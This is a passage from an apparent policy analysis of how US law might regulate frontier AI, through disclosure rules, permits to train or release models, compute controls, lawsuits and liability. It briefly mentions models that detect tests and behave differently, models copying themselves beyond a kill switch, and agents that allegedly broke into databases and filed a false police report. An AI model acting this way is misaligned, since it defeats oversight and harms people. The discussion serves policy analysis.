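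Evidence from other industries is mixed. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that the policy reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across the region. Disclosure should work more easily for restaurants than for AI developers, because a customer can read a grade at the door and eat somewhere else, while the people an AI developer endangers may not be its customers.

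Lawsuits could make published frameworks matter more than the fines alone would. If a model causes harm, the victims could use the developer's framework to show which precautions it thought necessary, and its risk assessments to show what it knew. The risk of being sued may make developers more careful, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises and fewer written assessments. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't set a minimum number of assessments.

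## Laws that would require permission to train, use or release a model

Under the disclosure laws, a developer can release a model first and dispute any alleged violation with a prosecutor afterward. If the law requires prior approval, the developer can't lawfully train, use or release the model until someone else agrees.

A court fines a developer after it has already gained from breaking the rule, whereas a regulator who refuses permission prevents the gain. Other businesses help make the refusal effective, since pharmacies won't stock an unapproved medicine and airlines won't buy an aircraft they can't legally fly. A $40 million fine might not deter Halyard, the fictional developer, but it would struggle to sell a model that no bank or hospital could lawfully use.

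Under prior approval, developers also cannot proceed until the regulator acts. A regulator with only nine lawyers will let many violations pass if the law relies on fines, but if the law requires permission, developers will have to wait while it works through a backlog of applications. That protects the public better, but it gives developers and ministers friendly to them a strong reason to push for hasty approvals.

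### From application to decision

Drug companies need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice. Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the agency its laboratory and animal results and waits 30 days, during which the agency can forbid the trial. Before selling the drug, the company has to submit the trial results and get explicit approval. An AI law could likewise require separate permissions to train a model, to use it inside the company, and to release it.

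A requirement to get permission before training a model has to depend on something the developer can check before it starts. In practice, this means the amount of computing power or money it plans to use, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Requirements to get permission to use or release the model can depend on capability tests.

Halyard then supplies evidence. For training, it could send a forecast of the model's abilities based on smaller models, a plan to protect the model from theft, and a list of results that would make it stop. For release, it could send test results. The law might also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

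A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, but the regulator still has to decide how much risk to accept. If it accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe for each model, and ten developers each trained four models a year, the total risk would be about 0.4% a year. Any such figure is an assumption, because nobody knows how to show that a model's risk is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10. Aircraft engineers can test a wing by loading it to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

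An assessor, either a government employee or a licensed private firm, checks the evidence, and the regulator approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions. If Halyard appeals, a court would usually ask whether the regulator followed the statute and gave good reasons, without repeating the tests. The appeal has to be quick, because Halyard could lose a three-month lead while waiting for a hearing. But if Halyard may train the model while it waits, it can get around the law by appealing.

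### Cutting off the computing power

A developer might ignore a refusal if it stood to gain enough. But training a frontier model takes a great many chips, which fill large buildings, use enormous amounts of electricity and mostly belong to a few companies. A law could forbid data centre operators to run a training job above the threshold without a permit, and let the regulator order them to disconnect a customer who doesn't have one. A cloud company has much less to gain from the model than Halyard does, so an ordinary fine may be enough to make it obey. This works less well when the operator is also the developer, as Google is.

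An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 50,000 of these chips about two months, or 1,000 chips about eight years. Newer chips are two or three times as fast, but a company would still find it hard to hide a run of that size.

Internal use is much easier to hide. From outside, a data centre running a new model for customers looks the same as one running it for Halyard's own researchers. To enforce a rule about internal use, someone has to read the company's logs. This is a good argument for placing evaluators inside developers. If the evaluators don't get full access, a waiting period would be weakened more than a ban on training.

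### What Anthropic and its chief executive propose

In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies planes. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay is milder than the comparison suggests. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would include developers that spend heavily on research but earn too little to meet the state laws' revenue thresholds.

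These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review the results. A government agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

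Halyard could release a model without anyone's agreement and then lose the right to release the next one, so this is not quite prior approval. The framework offers legislators several ways to limit the agency's power. Under one, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk, so it could do nothing about a dangerous model that a properly qualified evaluator had wrongly called safe. The developer's reports would have to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, but none of the listed remedies stops a training run.

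Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further. Its five principles, which he calls "an early outline" of possible legislation, would work as follows.

1. Developers would assess the risks before each training run and before internal use, as well as before release, according to UA.News, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous.
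3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to make its successors more capable. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) mentions narrow exemptions for safety and alignment tests. Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait.
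5. The authorities could block training or use when a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains.

The fifth principle is the biggest change since June, when Amodei asked only for a power over deployment. He said then that stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. A bill based on the fifth principle would still have to specify who sets the limits and how to measure whether safeguards have kept up.

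The waiting period resembles American drug law before 1962. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company gave up after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The old rule had kept thalidomide off the American market only because Kelsey was stubborn, and Congress then required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold.

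OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, supports limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such limits would presumably cover internal models too, since a model is no less capable before its release. But the statement doesn't name anyone to set the limits or any penalty for exceeding them, and it doesn't endorse a bill, so Halyard could agree with all of it without changing anything it does.

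### Whether the regulator would be independent

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large developers, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and keep others out. His first objection overlooks the June framework, which would hold equally capable models to the same standards and let developers quickly challenge decisions in court. His second is harder to dismiss because, although the framework's thresholds exempt small companies, a company growing towards the frontier would face the full cost of approval just as it became a serious competitor.

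Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry that the regulator would be too lenient. According to Common Dreams, they argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably predict a model's dangers, and that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Aviation gives some support to this fear. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX because its European competitor, Airbus, was winning orders with a more efficient plane. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing misled the agency about software that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had the legal power to refuse certification, but it relied on Boeing for the information it needed to decide whether to do so. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more.

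thezvi thinks developers could also game the paperwork. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as the document that really guides it. A regulator would need its own technical staff to notice such differences. Anthropic's June framework suggests funding evaluators from a common pool and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. Both would help, because an evaluator chosen at random has less reason to please the company.

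### Banning something that doesn't exist yet

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that equals or surpasses people's cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

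Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower definition, requiring AI to exceed human performance across "most domains". The difference could decide whether the ban applies to models already on sale. Current models write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions at least as well as most professionals, which is arguably already a broad range of tasks, but they are further from exceeding people in most domains. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids, so a bill with prison sentences needs a more precise definition than either.

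A law can ban something before anyone has made it. Many countries prohibit human cloning, though nobody has credibly done it. But those laws prohibit a procedure, and a scientist knows whether she is carrying it out. Under a law that limits capability, a developer may not find out that a model is over the limit until it has already broken the law by training it. Casar says the bill would also halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". A rule about how developers build models, such as a minimum role for people, would be easier to write and check than a limit on how capable the models may be.

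The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules, and would then require developers to get federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If the government never set up the department, the pause would never end, which some supporters might welcome.

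Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. Prison may deter managers better than any fine, because a company can pay a fine out of its profits but can't serve a manager's sentence for him. The threat of dissolution is less credible, because a government that relied on a leading developer's models would find it much harder to dissolve that company.

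*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 without banning it permanently. The plan depends on other countries agreeing to the delay, so an American permit law could carry out only part of it.

### What Congress has before it

The bill closest to a bipartisan approval law is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over information such as code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Developers that refused could not release the model, but the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests.

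Its minimum fine is $1 million a day. In the earlier example, Halyard gained $15 million for each day it released a model early, so the minimum fine would not deter it. The ban on release would deter Halyard if officials enforced it.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Sanction | Internal use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Training, using or releasing a frontier model | Government agencies, with licensed testers | Block on training, use or release | Covered, with a wait of 60 to 90 days | Essay |
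| Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 operations, plus revenue or spending | Independent evaluator, then an agency or court | Fines, bans on further deployment | Riskier models reported, training not blocked | Company proposal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Human-level ability across many tasks, with a pause on advanced AI | New cabinet department | Prison, dissolution | Covered, because the ban applies to development | Introduced September 2026, not passed |
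| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day, no release | Information on request, but no ban on use | Introduced September 2025, not passed |

Both bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. For now, sharing models with the federal government before release is voluntary for developers under an executive order from June.

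Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. If all of them supported an approval law, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to win these votes without weakening the law until it did little good.

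He sees signs that enough members of both parties might support "kill switches", or ways to shut a model down quickly. A law could require developers to demonstrate the switch before release, which would be a modest form of prior approval. The switch wouldn't help if the model had already copied itself to other computers, or if the people in charge of it didn't want to use it.

### Challenges in American courts

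Developers would probably challenge an approval law as a restriction on speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking until an official agrees. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act quickly and go to court to justify a ban. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated encryption source code as speech and struck down a licensing rule for exporting it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the court decided the case again.

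These cases help a researcher who wants to publish a model's weights more than they help a company that wants to run 50,000 chips. A permit law would be most likely to survive a legal challenge if it depended on what a model can do, such as break into computers, and not on the opinions it expresses. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States, accepting Congress's concern about the collection of Americans' data. A permit law limited to hacking, biological weapons and loss of control would therefore have a good chance of being upheld, while a ban on models that are too persuasive would be much more vulnerable.

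Challenges to the regulator's authority could do more damage. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that agencies need clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. An agency therefore could not safely rely on an old law to license AI training. Congress would have to state plainly in a new law that the regulator may forbid training and change the thresholds as technology improves.

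In another 2024 case, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court held that people accused of fraud by a financial regulator have a right to a jury before they pay a civil penalty. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue for every remedy would avoid that problem but give up some of the speed that makes prior approval attractive. The framework allows emergency orders that lapse if a court doesn't uphold them, which seems a reasonable compromise.

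Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opening and a moral duty to act if Congress doesn't. A state could require companies to get approval before offering a model to its residents. It would have more trouble controlling training outside its borders, though California could regulate the developers based there. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Under such a law, a developer might need permission from several regulators.

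### Whether waiting slows the leader most

A waiting period preserves the leader's lead if it covers every developer's new models, but not if it covers only a model that "advances the frontier", the phrase Amodei uses for Anthropic's own 14-day experiment.

Suppose a law makes developers wait 60 days before using a new model for research, but only if the model advances the frontier. Halyard finishes a model on day 0 and can use it from day 60. A competitor finishes an equally good model on day 90 and can use it immediately, because it doesn't advance the frontier. Halyard's lead shrinks from 90 days to 30, and a 90-day wait would eliminate it. A fixed threshold for computing power or capability would avoid this, because the competitor would also have to wait, until day 150.

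If Halyard sold the new model during the wait, a competitor could subscribe and use it to write code for its own next system, while Halyard's researchers could not. The law would have to delay the model's release as well, or forbid everyone to use the model that way, which Halyard could not easily check. A developer that updates its model every week could also claim that it never finishes training, so the law would have to state clearly when the wait starts.

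Some critics think 60 to 90 days is too short. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would then add a delay of 12 to 18 months, assuming that developers can't make up the time with older models, compared with 12 weeks for six waits of 14 days. In Gan's model, a delay of 12 months cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47% at best. But Yoon is right that the wait doesn't limit how much better each model may be than the last, and developers might respond by making fewer models with larger improvements between them.

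Amodei thinks American developers lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, so a delay of 12 to 18 months would also be longer than that lead. An American permit law can cover Chinese models sold in the United States, just as the FDA covers imported medicines, but it can't stop a training run in China. Amodei would therefore combine the wait with measures to slow China down. He wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, and to stop Chinese users from renting American data centres remotely. thezvi says Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Unless such measures delay Chinese developers about as much as the waits delay American ones, the American lead will shrink with every generation of models.

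American developers could lose their lead much sooner through theft. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing model weights from American companies. If it stole Halyard's new model on the first day of the wait, Chinese researchers could use the model for 60 days while Halyard's own researchers could not. Wiblin suggests that Congress require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. This would also be a form of prior approval. Wiblin thinks nobody in Congress likes the present situation, so it might be easier to pass than the others.

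## Lawsuits, court orders and liability

A judge can use laws that don't mention AI to issue an injunction, an order that can require a developer to stop doing something, so Congress doesn't need to act first. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which the judge can punish. Courts can also make a developer pay damages to people it has harmed, but the threat of damages affects a developer's choices only if it expects to have to pay.

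### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want two court orders. One would bar each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best system when the suit was filed. The other would bar AI systems from carrying out or directing research into more capable systems by themselves, which would rule out recursive self-improvement.

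Nagle notes in *Just the Docs* that the suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Despite its name, this law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, including one that is unlawful because it breaks another law. Here, that other law is mainly public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers health or interferes with the use of property across a community. The plaintiffs cite AI agents that allegedly broke into databases and, in one case, made a false report to the Philadelphia police.

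*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) mentions a California law that stops a developer from defending itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. This removes an obvious excuse, though a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Public nuisance claims have succeeded against an industry in California before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of legal products. The developers will want the San Francisco judge to follow the Oklahoma ruling, but California's precedents are less favourable to them.

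### Standing and the likelihood of harm

The plaintiffs first need standing, a personal stake that entitles them to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice being challenged. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the harms of AI, according to Boston 25 News. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of such spending in 2024, which may be one reason the plaintiffs chose a state court.

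A preliminary injunction applies until the trial ends. To get one, plaintiffs must show that they are reasonably likely to win and that waiting would hurt them or the public more than the order would hurt the companies. In California, a strong showing on one point can partly make up for a weak showing on the other. A court could therefore give great weight to an enormous possible harm even if it was fairly unlikely.

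Judges have been unwilling to extend this reasoning very far. In 2008 two people asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it created a black hole that swallowed the Earth. An appeals court ruled against them in 2010, partly because a speculative fear didn't give them standing to sue.

The San Francisco plaintiffs can quote the defendants' own executives on the dangers of AI, whereas the physicists running the collider had denied that it was dangerous. Courts generally admit such statements as evidence against a company, but some are stronger evidence than others. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He made it before OpenAI existed, and he may have been joking. Amodei's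 estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly is more serious, but it includes neither a timeframe nor Anthropic's share of the danger.

Florida has a better quotation in its own case against OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, OpenAI board member Paul Christiano said in September that he saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that the company wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

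Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of unauthorized behaviour persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs wrongly equate not fully understanding AI with being unable to control it. He also distinguishes proving that AI is dangerous from proving that the law lets a court suspend its development. A judge could accept most of what the plaintiffs say about the break-ins and order only that developers isolate their agents properly during tests.

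### Whether a court could supervise a freeze

A court can punish someone for contempt only if the order was clear, and "more capable" is not very clear. A new model might be better at programming and worse at translation, or a security update might happen to raise a test score. The judge could appoint an expert to settle these questions, but the expert would need access to unreleased models at five companies.

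California judges can decline to issue an order that would be too burdensome to supervise. In 2007 an appeals court did so in a case about understaffed nursing homes, partly because a state agency already existed to monitor staffing. The developers will probably cite this case. The plaintiffs can answer that no California agency has the power to limit AI training.

The developers can also argue that the legislature has already decided the matter. SB 53 requires them to publish reports about their models but doesn't forbid them to build better ones, and a court can't use the Unfair Competition Law to prohibit something that another statute permits. The plaintiffs would answer that requiring reports about a dangerous activity doesn't amount to permitting it. This answer seems right to the extent that California courts distinguish conduct a statute permits from conduct it merely fails to prohibit.

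OpenAI has made a broader version of the argument before, telling a federal court that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. It was responding to a Hawaii resident who, in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, describes asking the court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that they were safe. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that a 2023 class action asked for a temporary freeze on both access and development. OpenAI has continued to develop models since.

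The cost of security could be a more immediate obstacle. California requires private plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction to post security, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. In the earlier example, Halyard gained $15 million for each day it released a model early. If a judge used that figure for a six-week freeze, the security would be $630 million for Halyard alone. Judges have discretion over the amount, but a realistic amount for five large companies would be far more than four nonprofits could pay.

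The penalties for disobeying a court order are small. A California court can fine a party up to $1,000 and impose up to five days in jail for each act of contempt, and public prosecutors can seek up to $6,000 a day from a company that intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Halyard would earn $6,000 in about 35 seconds of early release. It would probably still obey, because its managers could go to jail and a data centre operator that knowingly helped it break the order could also be in contempt.

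### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, and on 28 September he asked the judge to restrict the company while the case continues. His motion would bar OpenAI from developing any model without independent safeguards and approval, and it also covers ordinary consumer matters, such as offering ChatGPT to children. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's claim that AI leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". This alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

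Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. If OpenAI agreed, the judge could turn its voluntary pause into a court order that OpenAI couldn't end on its own. But the order would leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue developing models.

Tom's Hardware reports that Florida claims it needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which it can do by showing that it is likely to win the case. The state would then not have to prove separately that waiting would cause irreparable harm. But the consumer law it relies on provides for injunctions that take effect "throughout the state", so a Florida judge could more easily keep a new model from Floridians than stop OpenAI from training it in another state. The San Francisco court is better placed because four of the five developers have their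 headquarters in California.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. The states also want to stop it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). Nobody knows how to guarantee that, so the order would amount to a ban. It also has little to do with most of the harms the states describe, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself. A judge could reasonably grant the other requests and refuse this one.

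| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Limit on development | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits, San Francisco | Five developers | No system more capable than each company's best, no AI directing AI research | Filed 12 November 2026, no known ruling |
| Florida | OpenAI and Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | Motion still pending in mid-November |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure alignment | Filed 14 October, no known ruling by early December |

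### Paying for harm afterwards

People harmed by a model can sue its developer for negligence. They have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and injured them through that carelessness. The American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. By this test, if Halyard could prevent a 5% chance of a $100 million break-in by spending $1 million on isolating its agents, it would be negligent not to, because the expected loss is $5 million.

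Competitive pressure is a poor defence to negligence. In a 1932 case about tugboats that missed a storm warning because they had no working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry can be careless. But outsiders may struggle to identify the precaution a developer should have taken, and a developer that took every reasonable precaution is not liable under negligence law for harm that happens anyway.

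Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply it to some defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developing advanced AI should count as abnormally dangerous. Courts would have to extend the doctrine to do this.

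OpenAI is contesting liability in suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. It argues that it isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has replied that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to avoid liability (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If an AI agent breaks into a computer by itself, there is no human criminal to blame, so the argument about a criminal's use of information is much weaker.

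### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability deters less when a company can't pay for all the harm it might do. Suppose a developer has assets of $200 billion, and its next model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $200 million.

Now suppose a precaution costing $1 billion would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion, so Halyard should take it. But it would reduce Halyard's expected liability by only $100 million, so a company interested only in profit would not. A smaller developer with assets of $2 billion would reduce its expected liability by only $1 million. Making liability strict doesn't help, because the companies still couldn't pay for all the damage.

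Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, by awarding punitive damages after near misses, which are smaller accidents that could plausibly have been catastrophes. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify. Suppose Halyard's model also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, and the precaution halves that chance too. If Halyard had to pay $98 billion after each near miss, its total expected liability would equal the expected damage of $10 billion. The precaution would then cut its expected liability by $5 billion.

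Existing law makes such awards very difficult. Punitive damages usually require malice or something close to it, and the US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, Weil's remedy would require 9,800 times that amount. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.1%, the award would have to be $980 billion, nearly five times what Halyard owns. Developers would also have a strong reason to conceal near misses or settle quietly with the victims. And some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first.

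Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, which would need a statute. Halyard could then no longer go uninsured to avoid the higher premiums for careless developers. If no insurer would cover Halyard, it couldn't operate, so insurers would decide which developers could operate.

The $1 billion precaution would pay for itself only if Halyard's assets and insurance totaled at least $2 trillion. At the end of 2024, all American property and casualty insurers together had a little over $1 trillion of capital to cover every kind of claim. Anthropic seems to agree that the market is too small. According to Athrappully's account of the nonprofits' complaint, it told investors in a filing of 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. A law that required full cover would therefore be close to a ban, while one that required only what insurers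 can sell would mostly affect small developers and leave the worst harm uncovered.

American nuclear reactor operators must buy private insurance and also help pay for accidents at other operators' reactors, which gives each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. The scheme provides about $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability to roughly that amount. A similar pool might make AI developers watch one another more closely, but victims or the public would still bear most of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster.

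Anthropic's warning to investors may hurt its defense in the San Francisco court. Courts usually refuse an injunction if damages would be an adequate remedy, but Anthropic can't easily argue that after telling investors that no insurer could cover the loss.

### Weeks for an order, years for a judgment

Florida's case shows how slowly even urgent litigation can move. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried to transfer the June suit to federal court and that a judge had sent it back by mid-September. The motion to restrict OpenAI's development was still undecided at that point, more than six weeks after Uthmeier filed it. Together these periods are longer than a three-month lead.

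Damages take even longer. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, 19 months after the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the victims' claims. The lead paint case took 19 years from filing to settlement. By the time a developer had to pay, it might be several generations of models ahead.

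A preliminary injunction can come much sooner. In March 1979 the US government asked a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge issued a temporary order within about a day and a preliminary injunction 17 days later. But higher courts can suspend such orders as quickly. In July 2000 a judge ordered the music-sharing service Napster to stop distributing copyrighted songs. An appeals court blocked the order two days later, although it upheld most of it the next year.

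A fast order against all five developers would answer the strongest objection to Florida's motion. Each developer would have to stop at its current level, so the leader would keep its lead. If the San Francisco suit succeeds, it would come closer to a common rule than anything Congress has passed. A company that wanted to slow down but feared its American competitors would have little reason to resist the order, apart from the lost revenue.

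However, the order wouldn't cover Chinese developers or an American newcomer, and it could last until the end of a trial. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI took about two years to reach a verdict. A freeze that long would last at least twice as long as Amodei's estimate of the lead over China. The order against *The Progressive* failed for a similar reason. A newspaper it didn't cover printed much of the same information in September 1979, and the government dropped the case.

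## When the government that enforces the law also wants to win

A federal law on AI would depend on officials who answer to the president. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this has a reason to loosen its own rules and several legal ways to do so.

### The argument for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before rejecting it. That case rests on four assumptions: that developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon; that a country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world; that every other country's security depends on who gains that advantage; and that at least one rival is already racing or probably will be.

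The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If AGI can do almost any intellectual job, large numbers of copies could speed up science and industry, and a country with far better technology could soon build far better weapons. If AI also improves itself, this might happen quickly.

Supporters of racing add that it is better to have AGI early because it could cure diseases and make people richer. When critics object that racing leaves no time for safety, supporters reply that slowing AI down could slow safety work too, since researchers may need very capable models to study and to help with the research. Someone can accept these arguments without being reckless if they think a hostile government's permanent victory would be worse than the extra risk.

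*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how the argument leads governments to give up safety rules. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. Companies encourage this belief. In 2025, OpenAI warned American officials of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". If the American and Chinese governments both reason this way, each drops its safeguards for fear of the other, and both end up exposed to the same dangerous technology.

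### Whether racing is in the racer's interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They reply that this leaves out the harm racing could do to the winner. The winner might lose control of its AI, or a rival might start a war to avoid losing. These dangers have separate causes, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others.

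The last column below, which is not from their paper, adds a risk of catastrophe to their payoffs to show how much this can matter. A catastrophe leaves each country with −10 instead of what it would have gained. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do.

| One country | Its rival | Payoff in the racers' view | Payoff with the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
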